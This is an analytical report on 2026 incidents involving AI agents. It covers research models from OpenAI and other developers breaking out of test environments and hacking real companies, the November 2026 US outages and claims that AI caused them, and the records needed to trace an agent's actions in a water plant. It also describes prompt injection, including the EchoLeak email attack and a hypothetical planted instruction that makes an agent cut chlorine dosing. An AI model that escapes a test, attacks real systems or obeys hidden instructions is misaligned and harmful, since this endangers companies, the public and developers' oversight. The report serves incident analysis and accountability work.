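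Meta and Google had similar cases. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) covered Meta's in early August. Willison (2026) noted that Google later confirmed its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, stopping each time after it worked out that the company was real. The contractor Irregular was involved in the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google, so they should not count as three independent confirmations that models escape from tests, and they may partly reflect how Irregular sets up its tests. They do show that models from several developers will attack a real company when a test makes it possible.

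### What followed

On 3 August the leaders of the House of Representatives' cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day, 15 Republican state attorneys general called the incident "unprecedented and alarming" and told the company to preserve its records. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena later that month. These demands for information may lead to new rules but did not impose any.

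Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that President Trump ordered work on testing models' hacking abilities in June, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed security officials. In the week of those letters, White House officials invited the leading developers to discuss a voluntary scheme for such tests. The break-in may have made the meeting more urgent, but the policy began before it.

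The companies changed more. OpenAI shut down the research model and put stricter controls on its infrastructure, accepting that the controls would slow its research. It planned to monitor its models' reasoning during tests and to centralize its incident response. In late August it was still pausing some work and had delayed its next model, Astra, which it has since released. Anthropic stopped all its security tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs. It also promised continuous monitoring and closer checks on contractors. Irregular began writing advice on how to contain such tests.

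Both developers changed their risk assessments. Before July, they had treated a test environment as a fairly safe place to run a model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic now wants such environments to meet the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

The July water attacks also drew a substantial response, but almost none of it concerned AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a trade group for water companies urged Congress to create a body, modelled on NERC, to help develop security standards for water utilities. New York announced $9 million in grants for protecting water systems. Both are sensible responses to exposed controllers, whether or not the attackers used AI.

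### Which explanation fits

The 2026 essay's criteria for judging imagined disasters offer one way to explain the difference. Its writers want an immediate halt to work on AI more capable than people, and they ask what sort of event could bring that about. They think an effective warning has to be likely to happen and timely enough to act on. It should also be visceral, sudden and unexpected, be attributed to AI, provoke a backlash against AI development, and have a suitable response available. All three events below happened, so they meet the first criterion. It is too early to judge the second, and the other entries are rough judgements.

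| Criterion | Monterrey | Minnesota | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visceral | No | Yes | A vivid story, but little harm |
| Sudden | No, details emerged over months | Yes | Yes |
| Unexpected | Partly | No | Yes, for many officials |
| Attributed to AI | Yes, by security companies | No | Yes, by the developer |
| Backlash against AI | Little | Little | Some |
| Response available | Ordinary security measures | The same, plus a proposed standards body | Several conflicting proposals |

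The essay gives reasons to doubt that attacks on infrastructure would change risk assessments. Attacks that interrupt daily life easily count as visceral. The essay contrasts the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which caused fuel shortages in the southeastern United States, with a more sophisticated 2015 attack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and was soon forgotten outside the security world. But people have been hearing about such attacks for years, so one more may not surprise them. If a foreign government is responsible, the public will direct its anger at that government. And the obvious remedy is better defence, perhaps with more AI.

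The Minnesota case supports much of this. People blamed Iran and poor security, and the proposed remedies followed from that. But the essay looks too optimistic about attribution. It predicts that investigators will detect AI's role fairly easily, because attackers will almost certainly use AI and may leave signs of acting at machine speed. In Minnesota the harm was obvious at once, yet AI's role was still unknown weeks later. In Monterrey the proof came from files that the attacker had failed to protect, and investigators can't count on attackers making that mistake.

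The Hugging Face break-in is harder to reconcile with the essay, because it drew a strong reaction without disrupting anyone's life. That reaction still fell far short of the essay's standard of success, since nobody halted AI development. Also, with eight criteria and three events, almost any result could fit the essay's account.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* proposes that who delivers a warning matters most. By this account, people took the Hugging Face break-in seriously partly because AI developers, who have authority on the subject, explained that it was important. The details of the Mexican attacks came from security companies that few policymakers had heard of.

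The two announcements come close to testing this idea. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Anthropic began its review and the officials wrote their letters only after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. Both announcements concerned the same break-in, so something about the second must have made the difference.

However, OpenAI's announcement added new information as well as authority. Until then, the agents could have belonged to a criminal, which would have made the event another example of misuse, like Monterrey. Once OpenAI identified the agents as its own, the event became evidence that a leading developer could lose control of its models during a test. Such evidence would give Anthropic a much stronger reason than misuse would to check its own tests, whoever reported it. A well-known developer's announcement of an ordinary criminal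 attack might have had far less effect.

In fact, one did. The essay recalls that in November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. The report made front pages, but it led to little beyond one congressional hearing, which also covered quantum computing and cloud services. Setting the essay's other examples beside that one suggests that authority may need to coincide with autonomy:

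| Event | Prominent disclosure by the developer | AI acted on its own | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state hackers, November 2025 | Yes | Mostly, under human direction | One hearing |
| Mythos model escapes its test environment, April 2026 | No, deep in a 244-page document | Partly | Little |
| Mexican government and water utility, reported April and May 2026 | No | Mostly, under human direction | Little |
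| JadePuffer, apparently automated ransomware, July 2026 | No | Apparently | Little |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Letters, a subpoena, a request for a briefing |

Only the last event combined the two, but it also followed four others, and repeated warnings may add up. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the break-in might not lead to regulation by itself, but it came only months after Mythos had alarmed American policymakers. Five events are too few to tell these explanations apart.

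There is also historical evidence that an authority's cooperation isn't always necessary. The essay that counted ChatGPT's release as a warning shot compares past disasters to see which led to international agreements. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet authorities at first kept quiet and then played the accident down. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days after the explosion, and governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months. Sweden could establish from its own instruments that a reactor accident had happened, whatever Moscow said. Hugging Face's records were nearly as good as evidence that an AI agent had been at work, but they didn't show whose agent it was, so the world had to wait for OpenAI to disclose that.

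That comparison identifies five conditions that help a warning lead to an agreement: existing institutions, clear attribution, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests align, and ready solutions. When the Chernobyl accident happened, the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, included both sides in the Cold War, and could draft a treaty quickly. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 led to a treaty in two years because a United Nations body had already laid the groundwork and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes for the gases responsible. Three Mile Island produced no treaty because the harm stayed within one country, but INPO later served as a model for an international association of nuclear operators.

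These conditions explain what happens once people are paying attention better than they explain why people start paying attention. The water companies had NERC as a model and could ask Congress to pass an existing bill. After the Hugging Face break-in, people disagreed about what the solution was. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wanted mandatory independent testing and disclosure of incidents. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), the head of CISA from 2021 to 2025 proposed a weekly council where developers and security officials would review incidents and near misses together.

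Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded instead that defenders need open models without safeguards that block security work. When the company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the analysis because it looked like hacking, so the company had to use an open Chinese model that it could run itself. Robert Trager of Oxford University, by contrast, expected governments to restrict open models with strong hacking abilities, and thought governments would then owe companies more help defending themselves.

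## The American outages of November 2026

In November 2026, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the bank JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had serious computer failures within six days. A member of President Trump's cabinet blamed AI on television while people were still working out the causes. At Hugging Face, by contrast, investigators had evidence of an AI agent before the public argument began.

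### Four failures in six days

Lichtenberg (2026) collected the first explanations from Microsoft, the FAA and Chase in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*. The NSA, which runs much of America's electronic spying, lost part of its classified internal network on 17 November.

| Outage | Scale | Duration | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | Outlook, Teams and Exchange Online, worldwide | Nearly 24 hours | An undetected bug from July, heavier network traffic and reduced server capacity |
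| Air traffic, 13 November | All departures in the country | Nearly five hours | A flood of data on the FAA's network |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Online banking and payments, with delays for other banks' customers | Several hours | A software bug in the bank's own systems |
| NSA, 17 November | A classified internal network | About three days | "Routine maintenance" |

The ground stop, an order that keeps aircraft from taking off, did the most harm. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though it cautioned that the stop did not directly cause all of them. The NSA described its own network trouble in rather mild terms, as a "temporary degradation" that left critical work unaffected. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that the agency closed its headquarters to most employees that evening and staggered arrivals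 the next day because logins put the most strain on the network. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the network appeared to be working again by 20 November.

Officials denied any connection between the failures. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that the causes were distinct and that no evidence pointed to hackers or a hostile state. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the timing "too coincidental" and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official view and report by 1 December.

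Whether the timing was suspicious depends on how often such failures happen. If outages of this size occurred at random about once a month, the chance of four or more in a given six-day period would be roughly one in 18,000. If they occurred once a week, it would be about one in 90. A year contains about 61 such periods, so at the weekly rate there would be an even chance of at least one cluster like this every year. Nobody keeps an agreed count of large outages. Journalists were also looking harder for outages after the ground stop, and the same reports mentioned failures at Apple and United Airlines that might have attracted less attention in another week.

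The outages could also have a shared cause other than an attacker. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that many organisations were patching and upgrading old systems at around the same time. A patch is a software change that fixes a fault, often a security flaw. By Clayton's account, the failures could have separate technical causes but all result from the same pressure to upgrade.

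### What people meant by blaming AI

People who blamed AI that week could have meant any of three things:

- An AI agent did something that made a system fail.
- AI wrote faulty code, and the code later failed.
- AI found security flaws, and organisations broke their own systems in the rush to patch them.

The first would be evidence about whether operators can trust agents with live systems, as with Amazon's Kiro. The second would be evidence about the code AI writes and how well companies test it. In the third, the AI has done its job well, but the people maintaining the systems can't keep up. That matters a great deal to a bank, but it isn't evidence about whether agents stay within their instructions.

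Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave his explanation for the outages on Fox News on the evening of 16 November: "I believe that it's the SI." SI stands for "super intelligence", which Lichtenberg explains is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, so Mullin did not necessarily mean a machine cleverer than people. The theory came from a contact in the technology industry whom Mullin would not name. The contact thought that programs that write code and repair themselves could overwhelm systems too slow to keep up. This could describe an AI agent, AI-written code or both.

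In the same interview, Mullin said he was 98% certain that the country was not seeing a cyberattack, and called the incidents unrelated. His statements are consistent, because an AI agent breaking a bank's payment system by mistake would not be a cyberattack. For the same reason, the many official assurances about hackers did not rule out AI as a cause.

Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and prominent critic of AI, wrote the next day that AI appeared to be partly responsible. He doubted that the companies were being fully candid, and told Lichtenberg he had "the same intuition as Mullin's contact". His doubt was reasonable given how Amazon had handled its outages, but an intuition that agrees with an anonymous tip adds little evidence to it. Marcus suggested that outside researchers might learn more from public logs, though this would be difficult for a classified network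 or a bank's internal systems. Fortune ran Lichtenberg's article under a headline about bank accounts and airline tickets being "under attack from rogue AI", although Mullin had said almost the opposite about an attack.

The public evidence for each claim looks like this:

| Outage | An AI agent acted | AI wrote faulty code | Rushed patch for an AI-found flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No evidence; the company denied it | No evidence; the denial did not cover it | No evidence; the bug dated from July |
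| Air traffic | No evidence; a technician installed the device | No evidence | No evidence; the work was a routine upgrade |
| JPMorgan Chase | No evidence | No evidence either way | Some, mostly second-hand |
| NSA | No evidence | No evidence either way | Good evidence of a patch, but only second-hand evidence that AI found the flaw |

Microsoft's denial was the most specific, ruling out both a cyberattack and AI agents. It still leaves open whether AI helped write the code that introduced the bug in July. AI may well have helped if Microsoft's programmers use it as much as Amazon wants its own programmers to. Chase and the FAA ruled out only cyberattacks.

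### The rush to patch

The claim about patches has the most support. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays a Washington Sun report that cited three anonymous people familiar with private talks in Congress. They said bank executives and the NSA had told lawmakers that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed their systems.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said much the same in public. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports a more specific account from his office, which linked badly implemented patches to the outages at the NSA and the banks. Warner was well placed to know what the agencies and banks had told Congress, but his office and the newspaper's sources may have been describing the same briefings, so their accounts may not be independent.

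*Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), from the fact-checking site Crosscheck, rated the newspaper's claim misleading because the official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted it. The FAA's explanation does contradict the claim, but it is hard to see how the other two do. Chase blamed a software bug, and an FBI official traced the trouble to software that the bank had released earlier that day. Both accounts are consistent with a faulty security patch. The NSA called its work maintenance, a term that covers patching, and Clayton said that the work involved patching PHP, a programming language widely used for websites.

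Crosscheck had better grounds for calling it unproven that AI-driven patching poses a new risk, the wider implication. A source confirmed to Matishak Clayton's account of the PHP work, but it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw. So the NSA's outage probably came from a patch, but the link between that patch and AI depends on second-hand accounts. For the Chase outage, both the link to a patch and the patch's link to AI depend on such accounts.

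Companies are under pressure to patch their software, whatever happened in these two cases. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Forlini reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

Suppose one patch in 10,000 causes a serious outage (an invented figure) and an organisation installs every patch in the monthly update. The chance of an outage that month is about 1.7% with 170 patches and about 13% with 1,400. If staff then have less time to test each patch and the failure rate doubles, the chance rises to about 24%. Real organisations install only the patches for products they use, so their risk would be lower, but it would grow in the same way.

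Specialists disagreed about how this reflects on the people doing the patching. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, called it "a failure of implementation" because the person approving a patch sees the AI's recommendation but not the other systems the patch will affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance thought the disruption was a necessary phase, like closing a road to repair a cracked bridge, and hoped it would ease as organisations fixed the underlying problems. His hope depends on organisations fixing old flaws faster than programmers add new ones; otherwise, the rush could last much longer.

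### A new device in Arkansas

The ground stop was the most disruptive of the four failures, and the patching claim does not fit it at all, because the cause was a hardware upgrade that the FAA had been carrying out for years.

The defence contractor L3Harris runs the FAA's telecommunications network, which connects more than 4,400 facilities, according to L3Harris' *FAA Telecommunications Infrastructure (FTI)*. L3Harris has been replacing the network's copper telephone lines with fibre-optic cable. Some of the radar and radio equipment is too old to communicate directly over the new lines, so technicians install a device that translates between the two.

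JC Post's *Kan. Congresswoman grills FAA boss on nationwide groundstop* (2026) gives the fullest account of the sequence of events, based on FAA head Bryan Bedford's testimony to a House committee on 1 December. Technicians first tried to install one of these devices at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, and failed. They returned on 13 November. The new fibre line had an undetected fault that kept the device from configuring properly, and the technician, unaware of the fault, "ultimately forced it through".

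That set off a cascade over the backup copper line. The device sent out about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second, which overwhelmed the older routers that direct radar and radio signals around the network. Modern equipment would probably cope. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy later called the result a loop of data.

At about 15:30 Eastern time, radar and radio signals became intermittent at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. The trouble affected both the main and backup lines, presumably because they depended on the same network. Duffy announced the ground stop, and flights did not resume until 20:15. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the network stabilised once L3Harris had blocked El Dorado and a second site, in Amarillo, Texas. A router that technicians had installed in Texas a few weeks earlier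 had also malfunctioned.

The parties then gave different explanations:

- L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre.
- Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the maker of the new device, said that the device had worked exactly as the installer configured it.
- Bedford blamed a bad installation and configuration, but also a flaw in the network's design.
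- Duffy said that the equipment was not defective and called the failure "our vendor's error", meaning L3Harris's.

These explanations are mostly compatible. A hidden incompatibility can be harmless for years until somebody configures a device in a way that exposes it. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reported that Bedford told the committee three elements had to combine at the same moment. As at Three Mile Island, several contributing causes were probably necessary, and each party emphasised one for which somebody else was responsible. Bedford, who had taken "full responsibility" in November, was a partial exception.

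L3Harris and its suppliers disagreed about what had failed. L3Harris said it had asked "the router manufacturer" for new software but did not name the company. HPE said that its device was not a router and that nobody had asked it for an update. The manufacturer therefore seems to be Cisco, which made the older routers, but Cisco has not commented.

It is still unclear why this installation went wrong. Technicians had installed 68 similar devices without trouble, so an incompatibility between the routers can't be the full explanation if the earlier sites had the same mix of equipment. The faulty fibre line is a plausible difference. The earlier record is also less reassuring than it sounds, because 68 installations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 4%, by the same reasoning that applied to GE's alarm software.

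### Who investigated

The FAA and L3Harris investigated together, and L3Harris also consulted the equipment makers. According to Fanelli (2026), in *FAA*, L3Harris was evaluating the router at its own laboratory in Florida three days after the ground stop. It was sensible to involve the companies because they knew the equipment best, but they all had something to lose from the findings. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois quoted by JC Post, expected lawsuits and thought it was "in nobody's interest to say what really happened".

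Even so, the investigators explained the ground stop fairly quickly. The FAA had traced the flood to two sites by 15 November. L3Harris announced the router incompatibility on 30 November, and Bedford described the faulty fibre line the next day, 18 days after the failure. After the 2003 blackout, GE's engineers took about eight weeks to find the bug in their alarm software. The FAA's task was easier because the network recovered when L3Harris blocked the two sites, so the investigators knew where to look.

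The outages followed several warnings. Hanson recalls a 2009 FAA outage that delayed 820 flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris. CBS News' *Before air travel meltdown, federal transportation officials received years of questions* reports that auditors had been criticising expensive, delayed contracts for years. The failed installation on 21 October was a smaller, harmless warning, and somebody could have tested the fibre line before the technicians went back.

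The FAA's oversight of L3Harris is also in dispute. Marsh (2026) reports in *Sources dispute FAA's account of oversight before nationwide ground stop* that anonymous sources contradicted the agency's account of it. ABC News (2026) reports in *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* that Duffy conceded at a Senate hearing on 2 December that there "should have been far better oversight". Ryan (2026) reports in *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* that Duffy also told the senators L3Harris had not handed over its logs from the outage. L3Harris disputes this.

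Shortly after the hearing, the Department of Transportation asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris. The request covers testing before installation, installation quality, network monitoring, and whether L3Harris misrepresented any of this. L3Harris said it welcomed the investigation. The inspector general had published no findings by 5 December. The permanent software fix had been requested from a manufacturer but not yet delivered, and the FAA was still searching the rest of its network for similar design flaws.

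### What officials did

The FAA's first measures were narrow and sensible. On more than 60 other devices, it switched off the function that had caused the flooding, and it halted the installation of new ones on 17 November. Bedford said about 1,500 lines still had to change from copper to fibre, so the agency can't put off the remaining work for long.

Duffy asked Congress for about $50 billion to modernise air traffic control, nearly double the previous request and in addition to the $12.5 billion Congress had provided the year before. According to Bedford, only about $10 billion would upgrade the system itself, while most of the rest would replace or improve buildings such as control towers. President Trump thought the ground stop had a "silver lining", because Congress now seemed willing to pay. Several lawmakers were less sure. Ryan reports that Congress's auditors had found in September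 that the FAA lacked a reliable estimate of the programme's full cost, a finding Duffy disputed.

The hearings about the other failures dealt more with security. *'What the hell is going on?'* (Geller, 2026) covered a House hearing on 18 November at which Mullin, Clayton and the FBI's deputy director appeared. Clayton testified that the failures were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes. Stanciuc mentions a new House bill that also cited how quickly AI finds flaws.

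Advance notice of major software upgrades is one measure that would suit failures like these. If an operator warned the organisations that depend on it before changing something important, they could postpone their own changes and keep extra staff on duty, and they would know what to check first if something broke. But notice would not suit every urgent security patch, because announcing an unpatched flaw also alerts attackers to it. Advance notice would probably have helped little at El Dorado, where the work was routine and nobody expected it to affect the rest of the network.

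### Whether anyone changed their view of AI

Some people did raise their risk assessments, but for patching. Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026) reports that Clayton warned Americans to expect more outages as organisations upgrade their systems. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the risk would last for months because organisations were patching so fast that they had less time to test. Silverman's *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months* reports that Smith attributed this to AI, which had made flaws in code much easier to find.

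Smith's warning is plausible, though Microsoft has an interest in presenting outages as a trade-off for better security. His warning also doesn't explain Microsoft's own failure, which the company blamed on a bug from July. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports similar warnings from former security officials.

None of these responses reflected a new judgement about AI agents. Marcus had been warning about AI for years, and the FAA's corrective measures concerned network equipment. Mullin came closest by publicly blaming AI for the failures, but the only evidence for that was one unnamed contact's theory. The explanations that followed gave no new reason to think worse of agents.

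The episode may still affect how people respond to the next warning. A cabinet secretary blamed "the SI" for the outages, but the largest turned out to be caused by a badly installed device. People who remember this could reasonably give less weight to a similar statement next time. Others will have heard Mullin's explanation but missed the later hearings about fibre and routers. They may count November as an AI failure, and a real one later would then seem to them like a repeat.

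Mistakenly blaming AI for an outage also makes it easier for companies to deny AI's role when it is the cause. If an AI agent at a utility caused a power cut next year, the utility could announce that there was no cyberattack and that a configuration change went wrong. Both statements could be true, and they would sound like the explanations from November. The utility could add that people had blamed AI for those outages too.

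## Records that would reveal an AI agent in a control system

The records that plants normally keep may not show whether a person or an AI agent changed a setting, especially if the agent used an employee's account.

### A chlorine setpoint changed overnight

In a hypothetical example, an engineer at a water utility logs in to a treatment plant's systems from home, asks an AI agent to investigate why the plant is using so much chlorine, and goes to bed with the session open. At 02:14 the agent opens the plant operators' software and lowers the chlorine setpoint for water leaving the plant from 1.0 to 0.5 milligrams per litre. The controller slows the dosing pump, and at 02:51 the measured level drops below 0.6 and sets off an alarm. The night operator then restores the old setpoint.

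In the morning a supervisor collects four records:

| Record | What it would probably show | Why it points to the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The current setpoint, and perhaps when it last changed | The command came from software that the engineer had open |
| Operator screen | Old and new values, the time, the alarm and a user name | The user name is the engineer's |
| Network monitor | A command that wrote a new value to the controller | It came from the engineer's session |
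| Account log | A remote login at 22:40 and no logout | The login used the engineer's password and phone code |

In all four matching records, the link to the engineer depends on a single login. The records would look the same whether the engineer typed the new value by hand or an agent entered it. Their likelihood ratio for agent involvement is therefore 1, and the supervisor learns no more about it from four records than from one.

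The network record may also be hard to read. Modbus, an industrial protocol from 1979 that is still common, normally sends a memory location and a number, without a user name. The monitor might show that something wrote 50 to location 40021, and the supervisor would need the plant's documentation to learn that this meant a chlorine setpoint of 0.5. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same "semantic gap" in agents that use websites. A record that an agent clicked some region of a page is of little use until someone works out that the region contained the "approve" button.

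The session's speed could reveal the agent. If the session read 60 different values in the four seconds before the change, it was probably not a person working by hand. Hugging Face recognised its intruder as an AI agent partly from such patterns. But an ordinary script can work just as fast, and an agent that clicks through screens one at a time may look like a person.

The supervisor also has to think to ask about AI. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, warn about "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use without approval, security review or logging. Their examples for critical infrastructure include troubleshooting and writing code with public AI tools. An engineer who broke the utility's rules by using an agent would have a reason not to mention it, and could claim to have entered the wrong value without contradicting any of the evidence.

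### What else the plant would need to record

Eight additions would make the event much easier to explain:

| Record or safeguard | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Separate agent identity | Did the engineer or an agent make the change? |
| Model and configuration version | Which model was running, with what settings and permissions? |
| Instructions and inputs | What had the engineer asked for, and what information did the agent have? |
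| Tool calls and their results | What did the agent do, and in what order? |
| Human approvals | Did anyone agree to the change, and what did the request tell them? |
| Synchronised time | Did the agent act before or after the setpoint changed? |
| Protection against alteration | Has anyone edited the records since? |
| Retention | Will the records still exist when somebody asks for them? |

Giving the agent a separate identity is the most useful first step, because the plant's existing logs would then record its actions under its own name. The operator screen would show that name beside the new setpoint, and the supervisor would know at once to look for the agent trace. Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on contributions from 23 specialists, want the record to show which identity the agent used for each tool call. An agent may act with the engineer's permissions in one call and with its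 own in the next. It may also hand part of the job to a second agent, so the log needs to link the action to whoever first asked for it.

The record of inputs should include everything the model could draw on when it acted, such as sensor readings, manuals and earlier messages. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend saving this material in full, because text that misled the agent may disappear when the session ends. Some agents also save notes for later sessions. If an agent had noted three weeks earlier that the plant always used too much chlorine, the note could help explain a change in the chlorine dose, but only if the log recorded when the agent wrote the note and when it reread it.

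An approval record has to contain both the request and the answer. The public accounts of Amazon's Kiro outage include neither. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the autonomy an agent was designed to have from the autonomy it had during the incident. For example, a utility's policy might require approval for every new setpoint, but an engineer might have switched off the approval requests because there were too many.

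Clock errors can implicate the wrong party. Suppose the agent trace records the command at 02:14, but the controller's clock is four minutes fast and logs the change at 02:18. If the engineer woke up and returned to the keyboard at 02:17, the engineer would appear to have made the change. Chlorine levels respond over minutes, so synchronizing the clocks to within a second would be enough, whereas share trading needs much finer timing.

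Protection against alteration matters because an agent using the engineer's account can do whatever that account can do, including deleting logs if the engineer has that permission. The simplest defence is to copy each entry immediately to a separate system that the account cannot change. The system can also give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from its contents and from the previous entry's hash:

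hash of this entry = H(this entry + hash of previous entry)

If someone later edits the 02:14 entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes that follow. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the utility should regularly store the latest hash somewhere else. The hashes don't help if the agent's software never recorded the action.

Logs must also still exist when an investigation begins. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires logs from systems it classes as high-risk to be kept for at least six months, but does not specify fields for tool calls, memory or delegation. A recent amendment postponed the requirements for many such systems, including safety components in water supply, to December 2027. Even six months may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually. AI developers may keep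 their records for less time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Under that default, if a supervisor at a utility became suspicious on day 45, the records would have been gone unless the utility had its own copy.

### Telling an agent's error from other causes

Once the supervisor knows that an agent was running, it is tempting to conclude that the agent made a mistake. The same setpoint change could have several other explanations:

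| Explanation | Instructions and inputs | Tool calls | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's error | Engineer asked only for a report; readings were correct | Agent lowered the setpoint | Hand tests of the water match the readings |
| Bad instruction | Engineer told the agent to use 0.5 | Agent did so | The plant's procedures require more chlorine |
| Sensor fault | A sensor in the town's pipes wrongly reported 1.9 | Agent lowered the setpoint in response | A hand test there finds 0.9 |
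| Intruder misled the agent | A document contained a hidden instruction to cut the dose | Agent read the document, then lowered the setpoint | The document's history shows an unexplained edit |
| Intruder bypassed the agent | No mention of changing the setpoint | No call matches the change | Another device had taken over the engineer's session |

The last row shows how investigators could use an agent trace to rule out the agent as the source of a command. If the controller received a command that does not appear in the trace, something else probably sent it, provided the agent could not reach the controller without leaving a record. A trace that complete helps investigators avoid wrongly blaming AI as well as missing cases where it was involved.

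Records of tool calls can narrow down an agent's error further. The agent might have chosen a sensible setpoint but sent it to the wrong pump, or sent a command that suited an out-of-date reading from a tool. Pustozerova and colleagues want records detailed enough to show whether a tool was broken or the agent chose the wrong tool, gave it the wrong values or took steps in the wrong order.

A real case may fit several rows. The engineer might have written "bring chlorine use down if it's safe", the sensor in the town might have read slightly high, and the agent might have failed to check a second sensor. All three would be contributing causes. The failure to check would matter most to anyone judging other AI agents, while the faulty sensor would mainly concern the utility's maintenance staff.

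Ezell and colleagues offer a fuller method for this kind of analysis, borrowing from the way aviation investigators trace an accident back through individual errors to the organisation behind them. They sort causes into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular job, such as a vague request, excessive access or a misleading document.
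- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry that action out. The term describes the agent's behaviour and does not assume that it thinks like a person.

If the agent did not check the second sensor, that would be a failure to notice. The cause might be that its software displayed only the first 20 readings, a system factor that could affect every customer. The utility could fix its own sensor, but only the developer could fix the display for everyone.

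Ezell and colleagues tried their method on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public accounts explained the attack, but not whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. Investigators would need the model's reasoning and the activity logs to tell. The same question would arise if a hidden instruction had made the water utility's agent cut the dose, and it would be more worrying if the agent had recognised the instruction as malicious.

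Under one research proposal, an incident report would name the exact model, system and tool versions and include logs with sensitive parts removed. Developers would keep fuller logs and a history of changes to the system, and share them with investigators on request. No one has to follow the proposal, but a utility could write much of it into a contract.

### Finding the agent's owner

Within one utility, giving the agent its own account is mostly enough to identify it. For agents that deal with many organisations, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared technical systems, outside the agents, that would make the agents identifiable and their actions easier to correct.

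Identity binding first verifies a person or company and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. Chan and colleagues compare it to a car's number plate and the register behind it. The identity need not be public, so a website might receive only confirmation that a real person was responsible, while a court could find out who. An agent ID identifies one running instance of an agent, because two instances of the same model can have different users, tools and histories. If the water utility ran five copies of an agent, the supervisor could not tell from the model alone which copy had changed the setpoint.

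Chan and colleagues also propose channels for people or other agents to report incidents, and "rollbacks" that undo an agent's actions. An automatic rollback could have restored the chlorine setpoint before the alarm, but it could not have removed under-treated water that had already left the plant. They point out that rollbacks help even if few organisations adopt them, whereas IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. A utility controls both its agents and its plant, so it could introduce IDs internally without waiting for an international system.

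An outsider's agent may carry no ID, or a false one. For that case, *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to find the account behind an agent that runs on a company's hosted model. It uses a "canary", a distinctive piece of content that the agent will pass on to the model:

1. An authorised body, such as the police, places the canary where it expects the agent to read it.
2. It notes the short period in which the agent does so.
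3. It asks the model's vendor to search its logs for the canary in that period.
4. The vendor finds the matching session and the account behind it.

A simple canary could be an unusual reference code. A criminal might use software that rewrites incoming text and removes such codes, so the paper also develops canaries based on meaning, such as an unusual combination of subject and tone. Removing those would also remove information the agent needs for its task. The paper reports that simple canaries gave near-perfect detection when the agent's owner was not trying to evade them, and that those based on meaning withstood attempts at evasion.

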